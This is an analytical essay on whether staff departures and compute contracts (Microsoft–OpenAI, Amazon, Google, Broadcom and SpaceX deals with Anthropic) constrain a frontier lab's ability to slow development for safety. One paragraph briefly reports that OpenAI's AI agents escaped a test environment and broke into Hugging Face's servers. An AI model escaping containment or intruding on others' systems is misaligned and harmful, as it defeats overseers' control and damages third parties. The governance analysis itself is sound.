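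*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this kind of skill directly, by how much compute a researcher needs to reach a given score. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, which costs about $94 at the March 2026 price. Stanford's natural language processing group reportedly had 68 GPUs in total in 2024. If they were all H100s, they could provide those 40 hours of compute in about 35 minutes, so a university can do some useful AI research.

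With a multiplier of 2.3, a group with a tenth of the lab's compute would still have less than a quarter of its effective compute. The lab can also use Opus 5.5, or something better, which would restore the original gap. Skill gives a departing group an advantage only if its members are better than the people and models that remain at the lab.

### Why catching up is easier than leading

People who leave a lab can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from an open-weight model. Amazon Ergo, the best American one, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs roughly the memory of 14 H100s, so a small company or a good university group could run it and adapt it to new tasks.

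Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index of capability tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

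The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

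Leading can take more compute than following a few months behind, because a follower already knows that a result is possible and often roughly how the leader achieved it. A follower can also train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. Better algorithms also help. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, they cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

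The leading lab has to pay for the experiments that fail. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not go directly into a product. If that is right, a follower that knows which ideas worked can skip much of the most expensive work. But it will finish after the leader has moved on, which is why Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up".

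A board that forbids its staff to release a certain kind of model can therefore expect others to build something similar within months, whether or not anyone leaves. Scarce compute could delay them for longer if the work is at the frontier. The open-weight models, though, are evidence only of what well-equipped companies can do. Amazon, which made Ergo, is one of the largest owners of chips in the world.

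### Staff who stay and object

Most people who object to a lab's direction don't leave. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including some from Thinking Machines (*AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

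The letter's signatories asked for help from the government and did not threaten to resign. Amodei signed it as chief executive of Anthropic, and OpenAI published a supportive statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that the world would at some point need to pace AI progress. Employees risked little by signing when their employer agreed, so the letter gives little evidence about whether staff could force a rule on an unwilling lab.

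In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (2026) that by 2 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling confidential information and sharing some of it with an outside safety organisation.

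The three disputed this in an open letter on 8 October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as part of work with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

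OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details. Outsiders cannot tell whose account is right without seeing the messages.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They warned that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, that fear could damage internal governance much more than the loss of three people, because part-time directors depend on staff to tell them about problems.

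Neither episode tests the exit claim. Nobody had offered or refused the signatories chips to use if they left, and the three researchers did not choose to leave. Scarce compute could be one reason people at frontier labs petition instead of resigning, as the theory of exit and voice would predict, but pay, loyalty and agreement with the employer could explain it just as well. Separating these explanations would require comparing similar researchers with different chances of getting compute elsewhere.

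### One departure compared with seven hundred

A single researcher who leaves a lab needs only a place on someone else's cluster, which several companies can offer even in a shortage. The lab loses some knowledge but can usually carry on, so a single critic's resignation rarely forces a board or chief executive to change course. By contrast, the mass resignation threat at OpenAI in 2023 depended on a company that could take in more than 700 people.

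The growth in frontier labs' compute has probably made it harder for a lab's whole staff to leave and keep working at the same scale, though a single well-known researcher can still change employers within two weeks. A company able to host a whole lab would be harder to find now. To match the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, it would need about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a third of what Google owned. About half of OpenAI's compute served customers, so a group that only wanted to continue its research might manage with under 900,000. Even that is more than eight times OpenAI's entire capacity at the time of the 2023 dispute.

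## What can a cloud provider make a lab do?

Even when a lab's staff have nowhere else to go, its board may still face pressure from the company that supplies the lab's compute. Much of what the provider can demand depends on its contract with the lab, and labs and providers keep most of these contracts secret. The best evidence comes from two regulators that had the power to see the contracts, the exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and the papers Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

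The FTC's January 2025 study covers three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The agency sent orders to all five companies in January 2024 and collected answers and internal documents until September. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to answer questions even when it has no specific law enforcement purpose. The staff do not present the study as a formal legal or economic analysis. They often attribute a term to "at least one" partnership without naming it, so readers frequently cannot tell which lab accepted which terms.

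Based on public reports, the staff put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, more than Amazon and Google together had invested in Anthropic. Anthropic had in turn promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, and the Google commitment was larger than Google's investment. The staff call this "circular spending", and it limits how much a provider can lose. One provider also noted internally that if its partner failed, it could resell the equipment or use it itself. A provider in that position risks less if it falls out with the lab.

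### Terms that limit where a lab can buy compute

An exclusive contract obliges a lab to use one provider, which leaves it without another supplier during a dispute. Under its 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The CMA, the UK's competition regulator, found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies on other clouds, but the published decision omits what Microsoft did. A board could reduce this dependence by negotiating exceptions in advance, for example for safety testing or for any capacity the provider fails to deliver. OpenAI won such an exception in January 2025, when Microsoft allowed it to get additional compute elsewhere, mainly for research and training.

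A right of first refusal is a looser arrangement, in which the lab must offer new business to its provider before going elsewhere. The provider can keep the lab dependent by accepting every order, and it learns early what the lab is planning. If the contract requires the provider to match only a competitor's price, it could also accept an order and deliver late. The contract would protect the lab's board better if it also required the provider to match the delivery date and respond to each offer within a few weeks.

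A spending commitment lets a provider demand payment but doesn't by itself let it decide how the lab uses the chips. The FTC's staff found that labs could spend the committed money on training, serving customers or storage. A board could therefore postpone a training run and give the same capacity to safety research. Stopping payment would be much harder, and money promised to one provider can't be spent on a replacement.

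Discounts help the lab but also increase the provider's leverage, because they widen the gap between its offer and the next best one. FTC staff found that some of the partners' discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but could not compare them with other private deals. Google publicly offered about 56% off some GPU services to customers who committed for three years. A lab that lost a discount of that size would pay roughly 2.3 times as much for the same compute. A lab's board can reduce this leverage by fixing the price for the whole contract and starting to look for alternatives long before the contract ends.

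In a shortage, a cloud provider's most useful power over a lab may be deciding who gets chips first. In early 2023 Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people, according to GeekWire. The FTC's staff also cite a press report from October 2024 that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers. Neither account shows that Microsoft deliberately held anything back, since it was short of chips itself. But a shortage would also make slow delivery a convenient way to pressure a lab, because the lab could hardly tell punishment from an ordinary delay.

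Firm delivery dates and a right to leave help with this. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic can cancel certain batches of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. But cancelling only helps if someone else has chips to sell.

### Terms that give a provider information and technology

At least one of the three partnerships let the provider's executives advise the lab's executives, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Advance notice gives a provider time to object in private, find another customer for the chips or prepare job offers before the lab's staff know about the decision. But a right to be consulted doesn't let a provider block a decision. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, so whatever consultation rights Microsoft had did not stop them.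 A board worried about advance notice could exclude safety decisions and leadership changes from the duty to give it.

Providers can also learn a lot from shared directors and financial data. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until 2023. According to FTC staff, one provider received weekly data on its partner's revenue. The staff were mainly interested in whether providers could use such information to compete, but a provider could also use it to estimate how long the lab could afford a dispute.

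At least one contract effectively prevented the lab from releasing a new model itself before launching it on the provider's cloud. Such a term complicates a staged release, though it does not force a lab to release anything. A board that wanted to test a risky model on a small number of the lab's own users might have to offer it to the provider's customers as well. An exemption for limited trials would solve this problem. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI still has a related obligation to ship its products first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

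A provider with rights to a lab's models may be able to continue when the lab slows down. Several providers in the study had access to their partners' core technology, and some had the right to test or sell it. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Another planned to train its models on its partner's output.

The clearest public example is in the restructuring terms Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025. These gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. The rights extended to models meant only for research or for use inside OpenAI. OpenAI's directors therefore could not have kept a model from Microsoft just by deciding not to release it. It is unclear what Microsoft could have done with such a model.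 The April 2026 announcement mentions rights to models and products but not to research. A lab could limit the danger by licensing only released models, or by handing over a model only after it passes safety tests.

Jointly designed chips tie a lab and its cloud provider together more slowly. Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on future versions of Amazon's Trainium chips. Like Nvidia's chips, Trainium has the drawback that its programming software works on no other chips. Changing clouds can take a long time even if the lab keeps using the same kind of chip. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

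The provider needs this collaboration too. One participant said the collaboration led to chips that did more computation for the money, and at least one provider wanted to ensure that a major lab did not train only on a competitor's chips. A lab's best protection is probably to keep its software working on two kinds of chip, as Anthropic does with Amazon's and Google's. This takes engineers' time, but a contractual right to leave is of very little use without it.

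### How the CMA judged Microsoft's influence

British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy and, at the top, a controlling interest, which means outright control of the votes. "Policy" means the company's behaviour in the market, including its strategic direction and commercial objectives. The CMA sees no "bright line" between the first two levels. It considers whether votes, board seats, loans and supply contracts make one company dependent enough for the other to steer it.

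The CMA thought that a contract to supply compute could give a provider control over a customer in some circumstances, particularly if the contract was exclusive. Microsoft's and OpenAI's documents suggested that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its hold over OpenAI's compute. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft could still use compute "to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI", even though the two companies had loosened their contract that January.

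It did not find that Microsoft determined OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had raised money from other investors and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with banks, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money. It had also sold a business version of ChatGPT to existing Microsoft customers and added features for Google Drive, which competes with a Microsoft product. OpenAI's dealings with other companies are mixed evidence. In 2023 it discussed with Microsoft a proposed collaboration with one of Microsoft's software competitors, and the collaboration did not go ahead. A deal with Apple did go ahead, apparently with Microsoft's agreement. The published decision omits most of the detail on both.

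The CMA assessed the partnership as it stood in March 2025 and gave particular weight to recent changes that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for compute. Its decision therefore doesn't settle whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI's policy earlier.

OpenAI's evidence changed during the investigation. At first it denied that Microsoft had even material influence, and stressed that OpenAI alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work, and commercial products. In September 2024 it made another submission about Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its potential levers. The published version doesn't name the inputs. OpenAI may have had tactical reasons for both accounts. A finding of control could have endangered the partnership in 2023, and by late 2024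 OpenAI was seeking looser terms and a new corporate structure.

Both accounts could also be true, because a lab can be completely free to divide its compute while its provider decides how much it gets. Suppose a lab expects 100 units of compute and plans to use 50 for customers, 30 for training and 20 for safety research. If the provider delivers only 80 and the lab won't reduce service to its customers, training and safety research have to share 30 units instead of 50. The lab's executives may then give all 30 to training and leave none for safety research. The provider has made no decision about safety and may not know about the cut. A board could guard against this by reserving a fixed amount of compute for safety research rather than a percentage, which would shrink with the supply.

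### The Microsoft–OpenAI contract from 2016 to 2026

The table combines the court exhibits that GeekWire reviewed with the CMA's decision and the two announcements by Microsoft.

| Date | Terms for compute | Microsoft's other rights |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft donates $50 million of compute over three years and becomes the main cloud provider | Mainly publicity for Azure |
| July 2019 | Microsoft becomes the exclusive provider | Licence to sell OpenAI's technology, approval of major decisions, and a right to appoint a director, which it never used |
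| January 2023 | Still exclusive; Microsoft must build a series of supercomputers and OpenAI must buy them | Exclusive licence, but not to AGI; no right to appoint a director |
| January 2025 | Right of first refusal on new capacity; extra compute from others allowed, mainly for research and training | Exclusive licence continues |
| October 2025 | Right of first refusal ends; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Stake of about 27%; rights to models until 2032, now including AGI |
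| April 2026 | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud, but they ship first on Azure | Licence no longer exclusive; OpenAI shares revenue until 2030, up to a total cap |

OpenAI could change cloud providers most easily when it was small. In 2016 it was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million. Altman moved the work to Microsoft after complaining about Amazon's terms, especially those on marketing. A year later Microsoft declined to supply computing for a project to play the video game Dota 2, because one of its executives thought the cost made it a "non-starter". OpenAI took the project to Google. In 2018 Microsoft's Kevin Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", as a customer with good alternatives can.

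In the 2019 agreement, OpenAI got $1 billion and a partner willing to build very large machines, and Microsoft got exclusivity and a licence. Microsoft also got a veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, mergers and payments to partners, because these needed approval from investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. This veto came from Microsoft's investment, so Microsoft would have had it even if OpenAI had rented its chips from someone else.

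In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. A financing led by SoftBank depended on completing the conversion by the end of the year, and the conversion needed Microsoft's approval. In the negotiations, Microsoft got a stake worth about $135 billion, a commitment from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of its cloud services, and longer rights to OpenAI's models. OpenAI got its new structure, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which it had held for only nine months. It's hard to say how much of Microsoft's gain was due to its control of compute, because its power to block the conversion already gave it a strong position.

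### Did more suppliers give OpenAI more freedom?

More suppliers gave OpenAI more commercial freedom. Six days after the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. In February 2026, according to Index.vn, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Two months later, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). The hold-up model predicts this order, with better terms following the appearance of a better alternative.

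Microsoft may have had its own reasons to give up exclusivity. The CMA linked the January 2025 changes to OpenAI's rapidly growing demand for compute. If Microsoft didn't want to build everything OpenAI was asking for, enforcing exclusivity would only have slowed down a company in which Microsoft owned a large stake. A shortage can therefore lead a provider to release its customer from exclusivity, which the simple hold-up calculation leaves out.

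OpenAI would still find it very hard to lose one of its main suppliers. By AIStockWire's count, OpenAI has signed compute contracts with a face value of $730 billion. Oracle's contract is about 41% of that total, and the $250 billion commitment to Microsoft is about 34%. These figures cover capacity that OpenAI has agreed to buy over several years, so they are only a rough guide to where its models run today. Even so, replacing either supplier would take a long time.

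Unusually, all of the roughly $300 billion in contracts that AIStockWire lists for Oracle comes from OpenAI, so a threat by Oracle to cut OpenAI off would be hard to believe. But Oracle would also lose heavily if OpenAI decided to grow more slowly, so it has a strong reason to object.

Amazon and Microsoft now sell compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic and have agreed to invest in both. If one of the two labs fell out with Amazon, the other might well take the chips, and Amazon would lose little. Having more suppliers therefore protects a lab less when its closest competitor uses nearly the same ones.

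OpenAI's executives are also the main users of its new freedom to choose between cloud providers. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, wrote that having several providers gave the company resilience and "compute certainty", which are benefits to the business. A board could use the other providers to resist a supplier that objected to a safety delay, but there is no public record of OpenAI's board having done so.

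### Amazon's and Google's rights in Anthropic

Anthropic used non-voting shares to limit its suppliers' influence over its decisions. Google owned about 14% of the company in mid-2026, and its contract limits it to 15% (Fortune, 2026). Amazon's limit is 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Neither company appears to have anything like the veto Microsoft held over OpenAI's structure.

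Google and Amazon have more influence through money they have promised but not yet paid. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion paid immediately and the rest dependent on milestones. Rijo reports that the filed contracts allow Google to tie the remaining $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue. Amazon invested $5 billion that month and promised up to $20 billion more. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes Amazon's conditions as commercial milestones, while Rijo reports that the contract ties them to units of computing capacity. In the same agreement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, which shows how much larger these partnerships are than the ones the FTC studied.

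A revenue target can discourage caution without any demand from the supplier. If Anthropic's directors postponed a profitable model for three months, the company might miss a target and lose part of Google's $30 billion or receive it late, even if Google never knew the reason for the delay. The risk depends on how close Anthropic is to its targets, which are redacted in the filed contracts, along with the capacity units tied to Amazon's money and the price of the chips. To remove this risk, a board could ask for the deadline to move whenever a safety decision delays a release.

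Broadcom, which supplies some of Anthropic's chips, also lends to the company. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent for the chips. The interest rate is 9% on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on notes issued during the contract's "Breach Period". Each $10 billion of notes issued in such a period would cost Anthropic an extra $400 million a year in interest. Loans of this kind are among the sources of influence the CMA looks for.

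Anthropic's main protection is that it divides its business among Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It owes all three minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and Google's share is the largest, at about 44% of the total, based on figures in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic can also end any of the three contracts if the provider commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Openly withholding chips to punish a safety decision would probably give Anthropic grounds to leave, but the right to end a contract would not protect it from a provider that refused to sell it more capacity when the contract ended.

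### Commercial pressure and mission decisions

Both regulators were investigating competition. The FTC asked the companies how far providers influenced their partners' strategy, including decisions to launch or discontinue products and to hire staff. Those questions were broad enough to cover a provider's objection to a delayed release, but none was specifically about safety decisions. The CMA examined who determined OpenAI's commercial policy. Neither regulator tested whether a supplier had changed a lab's decision about safety or its mission, and neither published report describes an example. Both reports leave out so much that the lack of an example is only weak evidence that this has never happened.

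The court exhibits contain clearer examples of commercial pressure. According to notes Murati made in 2022, the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most often that year was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her reaching this target was important to keep receiving Microsoft's investment. OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing staff in response. In January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT subscriptions, and added that "sooner is best". Altman had told him that OpenAI could be flexible about the date and the only real reason to hurry was a lack of capacity.

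In this case, a supplier pressed for revenue and a lab reorganised itself to deliver it. Microsoft's leverage in 2022 came mainly from its next investment. The claim about the target rests on Altman's account of what Nadella and Scott had told him. Nobody testified that OpenAI had dropped a safety test to meet the target. A company under pressure to raise revenue quickly may test less carefully, but that would need separate evidence.

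Later changes to the AGI clause came closest to changing a mission constraint. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft would then have no right to later models. This let the nonprofit's directors keep the most powerful technology from a commercial partner. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such declaration, and that Microsoft's rights would include models built after AGI. The April 2026 agreement then made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of OpenAI's technical progress. Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that this removed the last "until AGI" condition from the revenue share.

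OpenAI gave up the board's power to cut Microsoft off while Microsoft held a veto over a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted. A supplier plausibly got a lab to give up part of a mission constraint. But Microsoft's veto came from its investment, and OpenAI received valuable concessions in return. The public documents also don't show whether the directors resisted the change or welcomed losing a clause that could have started an enormous dispute. Neither regulator could have examined the change, because both had published their findings months before the companies agreed to it.

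## Do long contracts for computing power make it harder for a lab to slow down?

A compute contract can put pressure on a lab even if the supplier makes no demands, because the lab has to earn enough to pay for the compute. A compute commitment obliges a lab to buy a set amount of compute over several years. Providers want these commitments because they can borrow against them to build data centres, as Global Data Center Hub explains in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). In return, labs get a lower price and reserved capacity. Much of the best evidence concerns Anthropic, because it had to describe its commitments when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

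### What Anthropic owes if it uses less

Under a minimum commitment, a lab that promises to spend at least $10 billion with a cloud provider must pay the full $10 billion even if it needs only $8 billion of compute. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon work this way, with some adjustments and exceptions, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Zinner lists the minimums as $121.3 billion for Google by July 2033, $110 billion for Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion for Microsoft by mid-2033. Spread over the length of each contract, these add up to about $34 billion a year. Anthropic cannot leave any of these contracts just because it needs less compute.

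A short pause might still cost nothing extra under such a contract. If the two companies check spending against the minimum only at the end of the term, Anthropic could use less computing power for six weeks and make up the difference later. If they check every year, it would have less time to catch up. The provider also has to deliver the capacity before it gets paid, so a late data centre postpones part of the bill.

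Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

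The payment schedule gives an idea of how rapidly Anthropic's revenue would have to grow. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and spent $9.9 billion of it, or 58%, on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the larger figure includes the smaller one, payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would then need roughly $200 billion a year, about three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Its revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, and three more quarters of growth at that rate would be enough.

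Long contracts make it risky for a lab to stop growing, which is different from pausing for a few weeks. If Anthropic's directors held its revenue at the third-quarter level for several years, perhaps by refusing to release any stronger model, then from late 2027 onward its compute payments alone would exceed that revenue.

In December 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile, a level he expected it to exceed nine times out of ten. If it still plans this way, its directors could give up a lot of growth before the company became unable to pay for its computing contracts. But Anthropic signed its current agreements with Google, Amazon and SpaceX after he said this, and nobody outside the company can check what growth it assumed.

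### Why the published totals differ

Press reports in autumn 2026 put Anthropic's commitments at between $417 billion and more than $900 billion. The figures varied partly because the October filing left the official total blank, so journalists added up different parts of it, and partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts.

Sources disagree about what the lowest figure, $417 billion, represents. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes it as a deal with various providers signed on 31 December 2025. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, call it future leases of compute and infrastructure. The second description is more likely to be right, because Anthropic signed many of its largest contracts in 2026. The December date is probably the end of the company's financial year, and the $417 billion probably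 covers leases signed after that date. By the end of June, Anthropic had already signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

The $518 billion figure comes from papers that Reuters saw in September, before the filing was public. *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, summarises the Reuters report.

| Total | Date of the papers | What it appears to count |
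|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | October | Leases of compute and infrastructure, lasting from one to 20 years |
| At least $475 billion | October | Purchases from cloud providers, including up to $120.5 billion from SpaceX |
| At least $518 billion | September | Ten years of spending on AI infrastructure, with SpaceX at no more than $84.5 billion |
| $542–567 billion | October | The $417 billion plus an estimate for Google's TPU chips from 2028 to 2031 |
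| Up to $750 billion | October | The $475 billion of cloud purchases plus deals to lease chips |
| About $800 billion | October | Mowshowitz's rough total |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

Kahn's figure of $750 billion is almost exactly the sum of the $475 billion, the $150 billion upper estimate for TPUs and $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that Anthropic plans to set up through partners. The totals overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money twice.

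The November totals are the best to use, though they leave out the later TPUs, which Anthropic expects to cost between $125 billion and $150 billion. Including those chips brings the total to more than $1 trillion. Anthropic isn't bound to pay all of this. Zinner points out that the disclosed sums mix minimum payments with contracts that either side can cancel and payments that depend on future deliveries.

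### The SpaceX contract

The most flexible of the large contracts is with SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres in Memphis and runs its own AI lab. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms SpaceX published in June with those Anthropic published in October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion after full delivery, expected in December |
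| Maximum total | About $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| First date for giving notice | After three months, about August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice either side must give | 90 days | 90 days |
| Earliest end | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on 28 May that the company had asked for the contract to be short. The next day, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract. SpaceX answered that its business did not depend substantially on the deal. It said that either side could leave, and that the chips "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was scarce. SpaceX had a reason to stress that Anthropic was replaceable, since it would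 have had to file a contract on which its business substantially depended.

Anthropic pays for this flexibility. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. That quarter, SpaceX received about $5.03 billion from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Because the amounts are so close, SpaceX probably supplied most of the short-term compute.

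### Could SpaceX cancel and charge more?

According to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast in November that the exit clause gives SpaceX strong leverage over Anthropic. If data-centre capacity became scarcer, he said, SpaceX could make "the kingmaking move" of ending the agreement and offering a new one at two or three times the price, which Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept.

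He forecasts scarcity because he expects newly elected Democratic governors to withdraw tax breaks for data centres and slow down construction, which would make existing data centres more valuable. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned for a halt to approvals of new data centres.

Musk replied that both companies bear risk. SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap, he argued, and neither company should complain about the outcome. SpaceX has reportedly already had to cut its price once, after Anthropic returned some chips.

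Palihapitiya describes a textbook case of hold-up, but such a threat is limited by what Anthropic could get elsewhere and what it could afford. Tripling the October price would bring it to $9.3 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, so unless revenue had grown a great deal by the spring of 2027, the company would have to give up much of the capacity. Even doubling the price, to $6.2 billion, would take more than all of that revenue. A smaller increase seems more plausible.

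SpaceX would take a risk too, because it makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). The customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX could use the chips itself, but Bloomberg reported that slow connections to its other sites and a mixture of chip generations made Colossus 1, the first site it rented to Anthropic, hard to use for its own models (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Another customer could still rent the site, and would probably pay well in a severe shortage.

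Anthropic's other suppliers protect it less against losing SpaceX's compute than the size of their contracts suggests. SpaceX's maximum of $120.5 billion is about 13% of the $900.9 billion total, but if Bloomberg identified the customer correctly, SpaceX received about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Much of the capacity from other suppliers hasn't arrived yet. Microsoft's minimum commitment started only in November, and Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace a large amount of compute and would depend on how quickly its other suppliers could deliver.

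The software Anthropic has already built to move work between Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips would be a practical advantage. Forlini also reports that Anthropic expects a growing share of its compute to come from the data centres it is setting up through partners. If these open on time, they should weaken SpaceX's threat over the next few years.

The SpaceX contract is also the easiest one for Anthropic to leave if it wants to slow down. From January it could give notice, without having to prove that SpaceX was at fault, and stop paying for part of the capacity in April. Google and Amazon can't cancel their contracts this way to raise prices, but Anthropic must pay them until the 2030s. A board would therefore prefer the long contracts if it wanted protection from a supplier's demands, and the short one if it expected to cut back. A contract could offer both protection and the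 freedom to cut back only if the lab alone could cancel, and few suppliers would agree to that during a shortage.

### The price of six weeks

Six weeks of the SpaceX contract costs about $1.7 billion at $1.25 billion a month, or about $4.3 billion at $3.1 billion a month. Six weeks' share of everything Anthropic owes in the 12 months after September is roughly $8.2 billion, though the actual bill could be higher if the schedule counts only the part of the SpaceX contract that Anthropic can't cancel.

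These would be the costs of leaving the chips switched off, but a lab that delays one training run has little reason to do that. It can use the chips to answer customers' questions, run smaller experiments or test the safety of existing models. Anthropic's purchases of short-term compute are good evidence that it had other uses for its chips, since it is unlikely to have paid extra for compute while its cheaper capacity sat idle.

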